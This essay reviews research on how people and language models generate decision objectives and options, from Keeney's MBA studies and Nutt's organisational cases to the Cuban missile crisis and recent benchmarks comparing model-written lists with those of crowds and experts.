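Value-focused thinking depends on people knowing their own objectives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well MBA students know theirs. In the first study, 62 students listed what mattered to them in choosing a business school. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that applied to them, and marked which of those they had already thought of. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives and had already thought of 6.0 of them. They also ranked their objectives, and 71% had missed at least one of their own top five.

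People might rank their own ideas highly out of pride, so in the second study 70 executive MBA students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first.

The third study followed 28 students who had yet to choose a summer internship. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they thought of 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale, they gave the objectives they had missed an average rating of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

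Checklists encourage people to tick items, and recognising something is easier than recalling it. To check that the internship students were paying attention, Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which nobody had named. It received only 2.9. This suggests the students weren't approving everything they were shown, but it doesn't establish that the objectives they ticked had mattered to them before they read the list. On the other hand, the students were generous in matching their own entries to the master list, which made their original lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to meeting senior managers.

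Executives did no better at naming their company's objectives. In 1995 Keeney began hour-long interviews with 12 leaders of Seagate Software, which had recently been formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own careers, then sent each one a written list to correct. The merged list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed that the merged list represented the company's objectives, but group agreement is weaker evidence than having each executive tick the items in private.

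Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. But they cite Paul Nutt's research on organisations, which they say links a wider set of criteria to better decisions.

### Thinking too narrowly and too shallowly

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) showed students how many of their own objectives for buying a poster they had left out, then asked them why. Of 78 explanations, 49% amounted to thinking too narrowly, such as focusing on a few aspects of the choice, and another 36% to not thinking deeply enough.

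People are often wrong about their own mental processes, so the three researchers also looked for narrowness in their earlier data. They divided each master list into four categories and, for each person, ranked the categories by how many objectives that person had thought of. In the study of 62 MBA students, the students thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if category made no difference.

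But the researchers ranked each person's categories after counting the objectives recalled in each, so the fullest of the four would tend to hold more than an even share by luck alone. If a person has 14 relevant objectives spread almost evenly over four categories and recalls six at random, her fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average, and her emptiest about 0.6. These are almost exactly the observed figures, so this analysis is weak evidence for narrow thinking.

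Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gettys. Only 37% of students working on the parking problem had thought of any way to use the existing spaces more effectively, and only 10% had thought of painting the lines closer together. Once students said they had run out of ideas, the experimenters gave some of them broad strategies, such as finding more parking without building any, and gave others specific examples of those strategies. Students given the broad strategies added 1.7 limbs and 3.4 branches, while those given the specific examples added 0.5 and 1.3, and most of what the second group wrote embellished the examples. The students evidently knew enough to find many of the missing options, but the way they had defined the problem did not bring those options to mind.

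Students who came back to the problem after a week added only 0.9 limbs on average, and most of their new ideas were variations on old ones. Training helped somewhat more. One group briefly learned how to analyse shortages, practised on famine in India, and then returned to the parking problem. They added 1.5 limbs, compared with 0.7 for students who just had another session. Students who spent the same time memorising their earlier answers added 1.0, which was not reliably fewer than the trained group, but the trained students explored more of the indirect strategies and more ways to reduce the number of people who needed to park.

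### Prompts that help and prompts that don't

Bond and colleagues tried to counter shallow thinking in an experiment with 295 MBA students. The students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

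| Prompt after the first list | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

The students had started with 6.4 objectives on average, and they rated the ones they added about as important as the originals (7.2 versus 7.3). Most of the improvement came with the warning, which fits Gettys's finding that people stop because they believe they are nearly done. A numerical target increased the count further, though someone told to write nine more objectives may split one into two. Category headings had little statistically reliable effect once people had read the warning.

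Showing people examples can lead them to miss more options. In one experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a school, starting with a blank page, five category headings, or four sample objectives. Students given the headings listed more objectives than those given a blank page (12.7 against 9.2), but the master list showed that both groups had missed 7.9 relevant ones. Students given the samples had missed 10.8. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set can make the others harder to recall. However, three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, and a more varied set might have done less harm.

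An earlier experiment that Gettys describes suggests that the effect of a suggestion depends on whether people would have thought of it anyway. Participants had to guess what a place was from clues: people spent little time there, it had unusual smells, and it was open only in business hours. Those who first read the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who read "dump" tended to think of chemical plants and sewage works. A suggestion that fitted the common interpretation of the clues changed people's lists very little, but one that fitted a rare interpretation led to lists with more kinds of answer. Researchers in the laboratory also asked people for an explanation that fitted the clues "for another reason", and the original suggestion barely influenced those who found one. Role-playing was less useful. Students who took the part of hostages, guerrillas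 or French officials in an embassy siege listed much the same actions for the French government.

These results suggest that people using any advisor that supplies a list would do well to write their own list first, assume it is about half complete, and ask the advisor for other kinds of approach before asking for more examples of one kind.

### Objectives as prompts for options

An objective can work like one of Gettys's broad strategies, because it gives people a direction to search in without naming an action. In a 1997 paper on aids for eliciting options, Butler and Scherer examined both the number and the quality of the options people produce. Siebert and Keeney's *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015) reports five studies on decisions that mattered personally to the participants.

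In the first study, participants identified fewer than half of their options, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they found. The other four studies tested ways of using objectives as prompts, and these prompts increased both the number and the quality of the options people created.

If the options people miss are as good on average as the ones they find, finding half of all the options is like drawing half at random, and they are as likely to miss the best one as to find it. They would lose little by having a short list if they thought of their best options first. In the random-draw model, someone who finds five of ten options would gain about 0.38 standard deviations from seeing the other five, provided she can judge them well.

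In *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016), Siebert reported that experience and objectives each raised the quality of people's options, and that prompting with objectives helped participants whatever their level of experience. Keeney developed value-focused thinking and has an interest in its success, so tests by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful. People also forget about half of their objectives, and they can't be prompted with objectives that nobody has stated. This is one reason to ask other people, or a language model, to propose objectives as well.

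### When the first idea is the best

Research on sport and emergencies seems to point the other way. In 2003 the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed 85 handball players videos of attacks that froze at the moment of decision. Each player named the first action that came to mind, listed any others that seemed suitable, and then chose the best. First ideas were better on average than later ones, and players who listed more options tended to make worse choices. Johnson and Raab called going with the first idea "take the first", and argued that in a familiar task the first action to come to mind is the one most strongly associated with the situation, which is usually a good one.

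Gary Klein reached a similar view by interviewing experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders said they seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of an action that usually works for it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or went on to another. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The interviews relied on the commanders' memories and could not reveal a better action that nobody had considered. Klein later tested the idea on chess players, whose moves other people can judge, and found that the first moves players considered were much better than chance.

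These findings are compatible with the Oklahoma results because the studies made different comparisons. Johnson and Raab compared a player's first idea with his own later ones, while Gettys compared a person's whole list with everyone else's. A person's first idea can be the best on their list even when the list omits most of the good options. On the parking problem, the option most students listed was the second best in the tree.

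Gettys's model of option generation starts with recognition. If a car won't start on a cold morning, the driver remembers what worked last time, perhaps calling a taxi. She turns to analysis only if such memories fail. She then works out how her situation differs from her goal, looks for something that would reduce the difference, and imagines trying it. On this account, the quality of the first idea depends on how closely the present problem matches the remembered ones.

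The case for going with the first idea is strongest when a person has faced many similar situations and quickly learned how each turned out. A handball player sees within seconds whether a pass worked. But a health commissioner may decide the future of a community hospital once or twice in a career, and years may pass before anyone knows the result, by which time much else has changed. That kind of experience makes people confident in their first ideas but does little to improve them.

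Time also matters. A fire spreads while its commander thinks, so a better option found ten minutes later may be useless, whereas the Rothbury commissioners had most of a year between closing the ward and deciding its future. The number of possible kinds of action matters too. A handball player can pass, shoot or keep the ball, and has trained for all three. The parking problem had at least six broad strategies, and any one student would have had no reason to practise most of them. When several actions can go ahead together, as with parking, a later idea can be useful even if it is no better than the first.

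Longer lists also require judgement. The handball players who listed more options sometimes abandoned a good first idea, as the theory predicts when someone adds weak options to a strong one and can't tell them apart. Gettys's scoring could not detect this harm, because his participants never had to choose and adding a poor action did not affect the total for the good ones.

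## Case records of decisions in organisations and crises

The students who worked on the parking problem had no budget, no boss and nothing at stake. Researchers who study real decisions can observe people who have budgets, bosses and something to lose, but they have no master list of options to score against, because large numbers of boards never face exactly the same choice. Case records therefore show how many options people considered, but seldom which good ones they missed.

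### Nutt's 356 decisions

The best-known collection of cases is in *Surprising but true* (1999), by the management researcher Paul Nutt, who spent 20 years studying 356 decisions in medium and large organisations in the United States and Canada. The decisions included hospitals buying scanners, a bank considering whether to drop its Saturday service, and a car-parts maker choosing an inventory system. In each organisation, an executive suggested a current decision. Nutt separately interviewed the person who made it and one other informant, wrote up the steps they described, and had them correct the summary. He kept only cases where the accounts agreed. He sorted these by how managers had found their solution, and a colleague who repeated the sorting agreed with him 90% of the time.

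Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation used what it had decided on. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it, and a new information system failed if staff went on using the old one. Nutt reports that decisions that were used more were also rated as more valuable, but a bad decision that an organisation stuck to would still count as a success. His headline finding, that half of decisions fail, depends on the stricter of his two measures. After two years, 50% of decisions were still in full use, but 62% had lasted the two years.

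| How managers found the solution | Decisions | Lasted two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a ready-made solution | 223 | 55% | 41% |
| Copied one organisation | 25 | 59% | 59% |
| Combined practices from several organisations | 21 | 71% | 78% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 63% | 51% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Designed something new | 44 | 63% | 53% |

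The best results come from very few cases. Nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. One of the figures for combined practices is probably a misprint, since any decision in full use after two years must also have lasted two years.

The table also can't show that the search itself helped, because the two groups of managers began differently. All 223 who took a ready-made solution had started from an idea or from the analysis of a problem. All 133 who looked further had first set an objective or shown colleagues that similar organisations were performing better. Keeney would expect the objectives themselves to account for some of the benefit.

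### How the figures changed in retelling

Nutt directly compares decisions with one option and decisions with several in a short passage. Managers considered multiple options in fewer than 20% of decisions, and the success rate was 70% when they did and 56% when they didn't. He gives no counts and doesn't say which measure of use these success rates are based on.

Popular accounts give different numbers. Chip Heath writes in McKinsey Quarterly that 70% of important strategic decisions have exactly one alternative. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* gives the same figure and adds that over half of those decisions failed, compared with less than a third of the rest. The failure rates usually quoted, 52% and 32%, appear in *Decisive*, a 2013 book by Chip and Dan Heath. Their count of options comes from Nutt's earlier study of 168 decisions, published in 1993 as *The Identification of Solution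 Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*.

The 1999 article lists that study among its sources and covers more than twice as many decisions. In the larger set, decisions with a single option are even more common, at over 80%, but the gap in failure rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14 (44% against 30%). If about 70 of the 356 decisions had several options, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 26 points. "Failed" also means only that the organisation did not keep using the decision, which is narrower than most readers would assume.

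Nutt recommended a wider search in a 2004 article, *Expanding the Search for Alternatives During Strategic Decision-Making*. By then his collection had grown to more than 400 decisions. In *Why Decisions Fail*, he describes managers who adopt the first idea they come across and spend years trying to make it work.

### One German firm and eight computer makers

Gemünden and Hauschildt (1985), in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*, studied a single company. According to a summary by nishio, in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, the firm had 1,380 employees and its managers made 83 decisions in a year and a half. Eight years later the same management team rated each decision very good, satisfactory or poor. Each decision had two, three or four options. With three options, the ratio of very good decisions to the others was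 16.7 times higher than with two.

That figure is a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of percentages exaggerates the difference. If 10% of the two-option decisions had been very good, odds 16.7 times higher would mean that 65% of the three-option decisions were very good, which is six and a half times the share. Heath describes what seems to be the same study as finding six times as many "hits" with two alternatives as with one. The two accounts are consistent if the original study counted leaving things as they were as an option.

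The four decisions with four options turned out worse, but all concerned highly complex problems. Four cases are also too few to show that a fourth option does harm.

People usually excuse a short list of options by saying they lacked time. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined this explanation at eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and IBM's arrival were upsetting the industry. Researchers interviewed every member of each top management team and timed each decision from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and 18 months.

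The fast firms considered more alternatives than the slow ones and compared them side by side. Slow firms tended to work on one option until it fell through and then look for another. Eisenhardt's explanation is that comparison quickly exposes an option's weaknesses and gives executives the confidence to commit, while a second option gives them a fallback. Two of her firms faced similar choices. The one she calls Zap took three months to decide whether to form an alliance or sell shares to the public, while Neutron took 12 months to decide whether to form an alliance.

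Eisenhardt drew her propositions from these eight firms, so testing them requires other firms. She also links fast decisions to better performance, but a firm that is doing well may find it easier to decide quickly. Still, the cases show that considering several options doesn't have to take longer than considering one.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On the morning of October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He secretly recorded many of the meetings that followed, so historians can hear when each option came up, which is rarely possible.

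The first meeting, shortly before noon, was mostly about bombing. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioned a naval blockade as a way to keep new missiles out once an air strike had destroyed the ones already there. Towards the end Kennedy listed a strike on the missiles, a general air strike and an invasion, and said the United States was certainly going to do the first.

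That evening the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, separated the blockade from the bombing. He described a diplomatic approach to Castro and Khrushchev, a middle course of open surveillance and a blockade against further weapons, and a military attack. He complained that nobody had properly considered the consequences of any of them. He also questioned the problem itself, arguing that the missiles barely changed the military balance and caused mainly political trouble. Over the next two days the middle course split in two. Some advisers wanted a blockade that would lead to talks, and others wanted one with an ultimatum, followed by a strike if the missiles stayed.

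Several procedures gave these ideas time to develop. Kennedy kept the discovery secret until his broadcast on October 22, which gave the group almost a week. He brought in people from outside his usual circle, including Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and he stayed away from some of the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalls in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the advisers talked as equals and had no chairman. On October 19 they split into groups to write the cases for the strike and the blockade, each with a draft speech and plans for whatever might go wrong. The groups swapped papers, criticised each other's and revised their own. The next day the president chose the blockade and kept the air strike in reserve.

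The Navy had begun contingency planning for a blockade early in October, so the idea did not originate with these procedures. On the first morning, the blockade was only a suggested accessory to the air strike. By the weekend, the advisers had developed it into a separate option that the president could choose, with enough detail to compare it with bombing.

It is harder to say how much credit the procedures deserve. The working groups met at the State Department, away from Kennedy's microphones, so the record of their meetings depends on notes and memoirs. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy sounds more warlike in the early meetings than he does in his own book. The advisers also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which made an invasion far more dangerous than they supposed. The blockade was dangerous too. On October 27, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine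 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Comparing the options carefully could not have removed that risk, because neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew about it.

### Nineteen crises

To look beyond single cases, the psychologists Gregory Herek and Irving Janis and the political scientist Paul Huth studied 19 international crises that American governments had faced since the Second World War. For their 1987 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they searched historians' accounts for seven symptoms of poor decision making. Two of these were a gross failure to survey the alternatives and a failure to reconsider options that the group had rejected early on. The other five concerned objectives, risks, information, bias and planning. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had turned out.

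Crises with more symptoms tended to end with more damage to American interests (a correlation of 0.64) and increased international conflict (0.62). With only 19 cases, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.85. Both correlations are also based on the total of all seven symptoms, so they can't show what a fuller list of options contributes by itself.

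In 1989 the political scientist David Welch criticised the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis, which Herek, Janis and Huth had considered a model of good procedure. Welch argued that newer evidence revealed several of the symptoms in that crisis too. The three replied that he had misread both the evidence and their criteria. Their disagreement exposes a weakness in the method. A historian who knows that a crisis ended well may describe the discussion as thorough, and coders who rely on histories inherit that judgement. Using separate experts to judge the outcomes doesn't solve this, because the histories were written after the outcomes were known.

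### Do more options cause better results?

Nutt's success rates could differ because managers consider several options more often when the problem is easy. Suppose decisions about easy problems succeed 80% of the time and decisions about hard ones 45%, however many options managers consider. Difficulty alone would then produce Nutt's success rates of 70% for multi-option decisions and 56% for the others if about 71% of the multi-option decisions were about easy problems, compared with 31% of the others. That imbalance is large but possible.

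Nutt's work is inconsistent on how much the situation matters. In his book, he maintains that the best practices work whatever the situation. In his 1993 study, however, repeated searches did well when importance and urgency were low and staff support was good, conditions that suggest an easy problem. But difficulty can also lead people to list more options, as seems to have happened in the German firm's four-option decisions. *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt's 1998 study of 317 decisions, uses the number of alternatives as one measure of complexity. If people list more options for hard problems, the raw comparison understates the value of the extra options.

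Pressure might also reduce the number of options considered and separately worsen the outcome. In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) studied executives at 263 manufacturers that had opened or expanded plants or planned to. The number of alternatives they considered was only weakly related to stress, so this explanation has little support so far.

The same correlation could arise if better managers both search more widely and carry out their decisions more competently. *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer* doubts that intellect often separates success from failure in complex organisations, but skill at winning people's support could still explain the correlation, because Nutt's measure of success rewards it. The German study is more useful here because one management team made all 83 decisions, so differences between teams can't explain the result.

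That study is more open to hindsight bias, because its managers rated their own decisions eight years later, when they knew how they had turned out. Nutt asked about current decisions and checked their use again two years after they first took effect, so his informants could not have adjusted their accounts to fit the final result. Each study is strong where the other is weak, so together they make the association more believable than either could alone. Neither accounts for how difficult the problem was.

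Even if considering more options does raise the success rate, it might not do so by turning up a better one. Nutt observes that rejected options help confirm the value of the preferred one. He counts a decision as successful if people use it, so a weak second option could raise the success rate just by making the first look good.

The number of options considered is also uncertain. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) question whether organisational decisions are separate, identifiable events. If a manager discards three ideas before a meeting and presents a fourth there, a researcher could count four options or one, depending on when they start counting.

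Based on the case records, considering a second or third serious option likely helps, but nobody has measured well how much. The records contain almost no evidence on whether considering a tenth helps.

### Options nobody thought of and options nobody would raise

A short list of options can mean that people failed to think of an option, or that they thought of it and kept quiet. Nutt's cases include both. At the Ohio Department of Claims, staff faced a growing backlog of social security appeals and worked out how to process similar claims in batches. The backlog kept growing until claims took a year. The director then discovered the cause by chance, a loophole that had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it. Nobody seems to have hidden that solution. The staff had assumed that the problem was slow processing, and asking why claims were rising might have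 saved them months.

An air-conditioning manufacturer spent eight years trying to build a part for a solar heat pump and never found a suitable material. The engineers presumably knew that stopping was an option, but once the chief executive had accepted the idea, nobody was prepared to challenge it, and subordinates were reluctant to report that it wasn't working. Nutt also found managers who used a decision to promote a self-serving idea and then gathered resources to justify it, which kept colleagues from looking into anything else.

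Dewett (2004) argues in *Creativity and strategic management* that top teams are less creative in generating alternatives when power is distributed very unequally among their members. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the heat pump case. Power can also lead people to pad a list with unacceptable options. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, joked that officials who wanted to keep the present policy would offer it to the president between nuclear war and surrender, a list that a researcher would count as three options.

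An option of this kind came up in the first week of the Cuban missile crisis, when Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up American missile bases in Turkey as part of a settlement. Colleagues attacked him for it. The government could use the option only in secret. On October 27 Kennedy had his brother privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and only a handful of advisers knew. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* after his death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut its explicit account of the deal.

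An AI advisor mainly helps when people fail to think of an option. With one, the Ohio officials might have considered why claims were rising, but the heat-pump engineers would have learned nothing new. It could perhaps help indirectly, because a junior employee may find it safer to pass on a model's suggestion than to make their own. But a chief executive who has already decided can ignore a model's suggestion as easily as an employee's, or ask the model only for ways to make the heat pump work.

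## Tests of model lists against lists by experts and crowds

The most direct way to test whether an AI advisor would think of options people miss is to give a model a problem people have already worked on and compare its list with theirs. Researchers have taken the human lists from crowds of strangers giving advice online and from decision analysts who had worked out an organisation's objectives in detail.

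### Advice from a crowd

Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, used 106 posts from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for advice on personal problems. They excluded medical and legal questions, moral dilemmas and anything that required specialist knowledge, so the problems were more ordinary than a decision about a hospital ward. Two annotators listed every action suggested in the comments, good or bad, except for jokes, sarcasm and insults. Commenters suggested an average of 14 different actions per post.

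To make lists comparable, the researchers split each suggestion into the smallest actions it contained. In their example, an office worker takes a cookie from a bowl in the kitchen, then learns that the bowl was a colleague's lunch. The researchers list eight actions, including telling the colleague, telling the colleague only if the worker values the friendship, buying the colleague lunch, buying a new pack of cookies, and taking more cookies. Two actions count as the same only if they have the same meaning, order of steps, conditions and people. The first two actions in the example are therefore different, because only the second has a condition.

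If P is the set of different actions a model suggests and R is the crowd's set, the two main scores are

crowd intersection = |P ∩ R| / |R|

creativity = |P − R| / |R|

where the bars mean "the number of actions in". Crowd intersection is the share of the crowd's actions that the model also suggested. It resembles coverage, except that R contains bad actions as well as worthwhile ones. Creativity is the number of actions that only the model suggested, divided by the length of the crowd's list, so it can be greater than 1.

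Suppose the eight cookie actions are the crowd's list, and a model suggests these six:

| Model's suggestion | Strict rule | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the colleague a new pack of cookies | match | match |
| Tell the colleague and apologise | new | match |
| Offer to buy the colleague lunch | new | match |
| Leave an anonymous note with some money | new | new |
| Propose name labels for food in the kitchen | new | new |
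| Find out whose cookies they were | new | new |

Under the strict rule, crowd intersection is 1/8, or 0.125, and creativity is 5/8, or 0.625. The lenient reader gets 0.375 for both. The two scores always add up to the length of the model's list divided by that of the crowd's, so every match the scorer misses raises creativity. Useless suggestions also raise creativity. The last suggestion is useless because the worker already knows whose cookies they were.

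Kostiuk and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters each and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They gave each model zero, five or ten worked examples. Llama 3 with ten examples had the highest crowd intersection, 4.3%, and a creativity score of 1.57. For a post with 14 crowd actions, these scores mean that the model matched about 0.6 of them and added about 22 others. In 75 of the posts, the poster named actions they had taken or would take. The best models suggested about 6.5% of those.

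Most of the additions were sensible. The annotators gave 372 ratings to a sample of the models' actions and called 77% useful, 11% somewhat useful and 12% useless or irrelevant. The useless or irrelevant share was 22% when the models had seen no examples and 7% when they had. But the annotators did not rate the crowd's actions in the same way, so we can't tell from the ratings which source gave better advice.

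### Why the overlap was so low

Taken literally, 4.3% means that the models missed more than nine in ten of the actions people suggested. The matching rule probably accounts for much of this. One post concerned a couple who disagreed about vaccinating their children, and one action the crowd suggested was to talk to the husband and seek a compromise, such as vaccines without a particular ingredient. If a model had suggested talking to him about his worries, that probably would not have counted as a match.

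People also find the rule hard to satisfy. When the two annotators split the same comments from 15 posts into actions, on average 36% of the actions on one annotator's list had no counterpart on the other's. Extracting ideas from the same comments should produce far more agreement than coming up with ideas independently.

For the main results, a program used Llama 3 itself to decide whether two actions were the same. An annotator checked 300 of its verdicts and found that about 99% of the "no match" verdicts were right. But a post with 14 crowd actions and 23 model actions has about 320 pairs, so if 1% of the "no match" verdicts are wrong, the program misses about three matches per post, compared with the 0.6 it finds. The true overlap could then be around a quarter. This estimate is rough because it depends on two or three errors in the sample. In another check, the program recognised 89%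 of close paraphrases, and correcting for that miss rate would raise the overlap only to about 5%. However, paraphrases that preserve every detail are easier to match than two suggestions written independently.

The upvotes also suggest that the program missed matches. When the researchers weighted each crowd action by the upvotes its comments had received, the best score rose only from 4.3% to 5.5%. It should have risen much more if the models had found the popular advice and missed the unusual advice. Since the models' suggestions are mostly useful, it is more likely that the program overlooked many matches than that the models missed nearly all the popular advice too.

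Model size may also matter, but Kostiuk and colleagues tested no larger models. Five worked examples raised Gemma 2's overlap from 1.6% to 3.8% without any change to the model, so part of the gap may have come from how Gemma 2 phrased and divided its actions.

Some of the omissions are probably real. But the people who posted the problems replied to 1,413 of the comments, so later commenters could learn details that the models never saw. Scoring a second crowd's list against the first crowd's with the same program would show what score a good human list gets. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the 4.3% figure that models miss more than people do.

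### Objectives for organisations

Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested a model on objectives, which can in turn prompt options.

They chose six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experienced analysts had developed and defended a set of objectives. The subjects were evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, energy use in the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving, and early-stage drug development. For each problem, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write a set of objectives. They described the problems in their own words to make the model less likely to reproduce the papers.

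Simon and Siebert used two prompts for each problem. The short one asked for objectives in a single sentence and told the model to begin each with "maximize" or "minimize". The long one also asked for only fundamental objectives and explained nine properties that Keeney recommends for a set of objectives. They scored all 12 lists on each property from 1 to 7, agreed on joint scores, and had at least one author of each original paper review them.

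| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can tell what each objective means | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | Analysts can get the information they need to score options | 5 |
| Essential | The list contains only what the decision needs | 3 |
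| Nonredundant | No concern counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | The list covers everything that might affect the choice | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Analysts can judge results on each objective separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | The list groups similar objectives together | 2 |

Most of the objectives were sound individually, but they made poor sets. Eleven of the 12 lists had exactly 20 objectives, whatever the problem. Many of the objectives were means objectives, such as minimising an automated car's response time, which matters because it makes the car safer. The long prompt told the model to leave these out but made little difference. Compared with the short prompt, it raised 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six.

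For someone trying to think of more options, means objectives do less harm than the scores imply. They cause double counting when an analyst compares options, but "minimise response time" may still lead someone to think of a better sensor or a lower speed limit. Missing objectives matter more. For building evacuations, the model left out risks to rescuers, the effect on friends and relatives, and disruption to the building's normal operations. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort.

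Completeness ranged from 1.5 for building evacuations to 6 for defence energy. Simon and Siebert suggest that defence energy scored well because the published objectives came from public documents, which the model may have seen in training. A high score against a published list can therefore reflect memory of the training data. Simon had co-written the defence paper and Siebert the one on drug development, so each was comparing the model with his own work. Those two subjects received the highest completeness scores, so there is no sign that Simon and Siebert marked the model down to favour their own lists.

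Keeney, who wrote the building evacuation paper, reviewed the model's two lists for it and commented, "Both lists are better than most individuals could create." He added that neither was fit for a serious decision analysis, because analysts should use only fundamental objectives to evaluate options. The lists had scored 1.5 for completeness, the lowest mark in the study. His praise is compatible with that score because people usually leave out about half of their own objectives, and the published sets came from specialists. A median completeness of 2.75 therefore doesn't mean that the model did worse than an ordinary decision maker would.

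But Keeney was drawing on his experience, and Simon and Siebert did not score any individual's list on the same scale. Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision*, propose a framework that covers input from both people and models, along with two benchmark case studies. Judging both by the same standard would show whether a flaw is specific to models or shared by anyone who writes a list quickly.

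### Better prompts and shorter lists

For two of the six problems, Simon and Siebert tried two techniques for getting better lists from the model. In step-by-step prompting, they gave the model nine devices that Keeney uses to help people state their objectives, such as imagining an ideal option and listing what they would want from it. In expert critique, they told the model what was wrong with its first list, but not how to fix it, and asked for a revision. Each technique helped a little, and the two together helped considerably more.

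| Property | Cybersecurity: long prompt | Cybersecurity: both techniques added | Drug development: long prompt | Drug development: both techniques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

With both techniques, the model cut each list to six objectives. Most of the improvement came from removing and combining objectives. Completeness rose for one problem and fell for the other. The revised lists would be easier to use for comparing options, but there is little evidence that they would prompt anyone to think of more options. The critique requires an expert who can spot faults in the first list. A hospital board without a decision analyst could copy the step-by-step prompt but might not know what to criticise.

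### A procedure for people and models

Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work in four steps:

1. People write their own objectives, and the model writes a separate list. People should go first, so that the model's list doesn't anchor their thinking.
2. People merge the lists. If an objective appears on only one of them, they keep it only if it is essential and adds something new.
3. The model improves the wording of individual objectives. People then remove overlaps, group similar objectives and take out the means objectives.
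4. People check the final set against the decision itself, and return to an earlier step if something important is missing.

They demonstrate the procedure on defence energy. They made up a human list of nine objectives, and GPT-4o mini produced 12. Six objectives were on both lists, and the researchers kept three more that were on only one list. Two of those three came from the model: protecting energy supplies from hostile interference, and reducing the logistical burden of moving fuel and equipment. The model then reworded all nine, and the researchers cut them to six, including safety, environmental protection, economic impact and mission capability.

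The researchers kept neither of the model's two additions as a separate objective. They merged protection from interference into a broader objective about vulnerable supplies, and removed the logistical burden because other objectives already covered its effects. The additions could still have helped people think of options before then. For example, someone thinking about the burden of moving fuel might suggest generating power at remote bases. It therefore makes sense to look for options while the list of objectives is still long, and to shorten the list before comparing the options.

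The example shows how the procedure works, but not whether it leads to better decisions. Simon and Siebert deliberately made the human list imperfect, and they did not test the procedure against people working alone or with an analyst. They suggest that the procedure may help with smaller personal decisions even without an analyst.

### Setting up a whole decision

Comparing options also requires working out which uncertainties matter and how the options will affect each objective. *LAMDA* (2026) tests whether a language model can do this from an ordinary written description. The method produces an influence diagram, a chart of the decisions, uncertainties and values in a problem, with arrows showing what affects what. A program prompts the model for each part, checks the result and has the model redo anything faulty. On a new set of typical decisions under risk, this led to better choices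 than using a model alone or prompting it to reason step by step.

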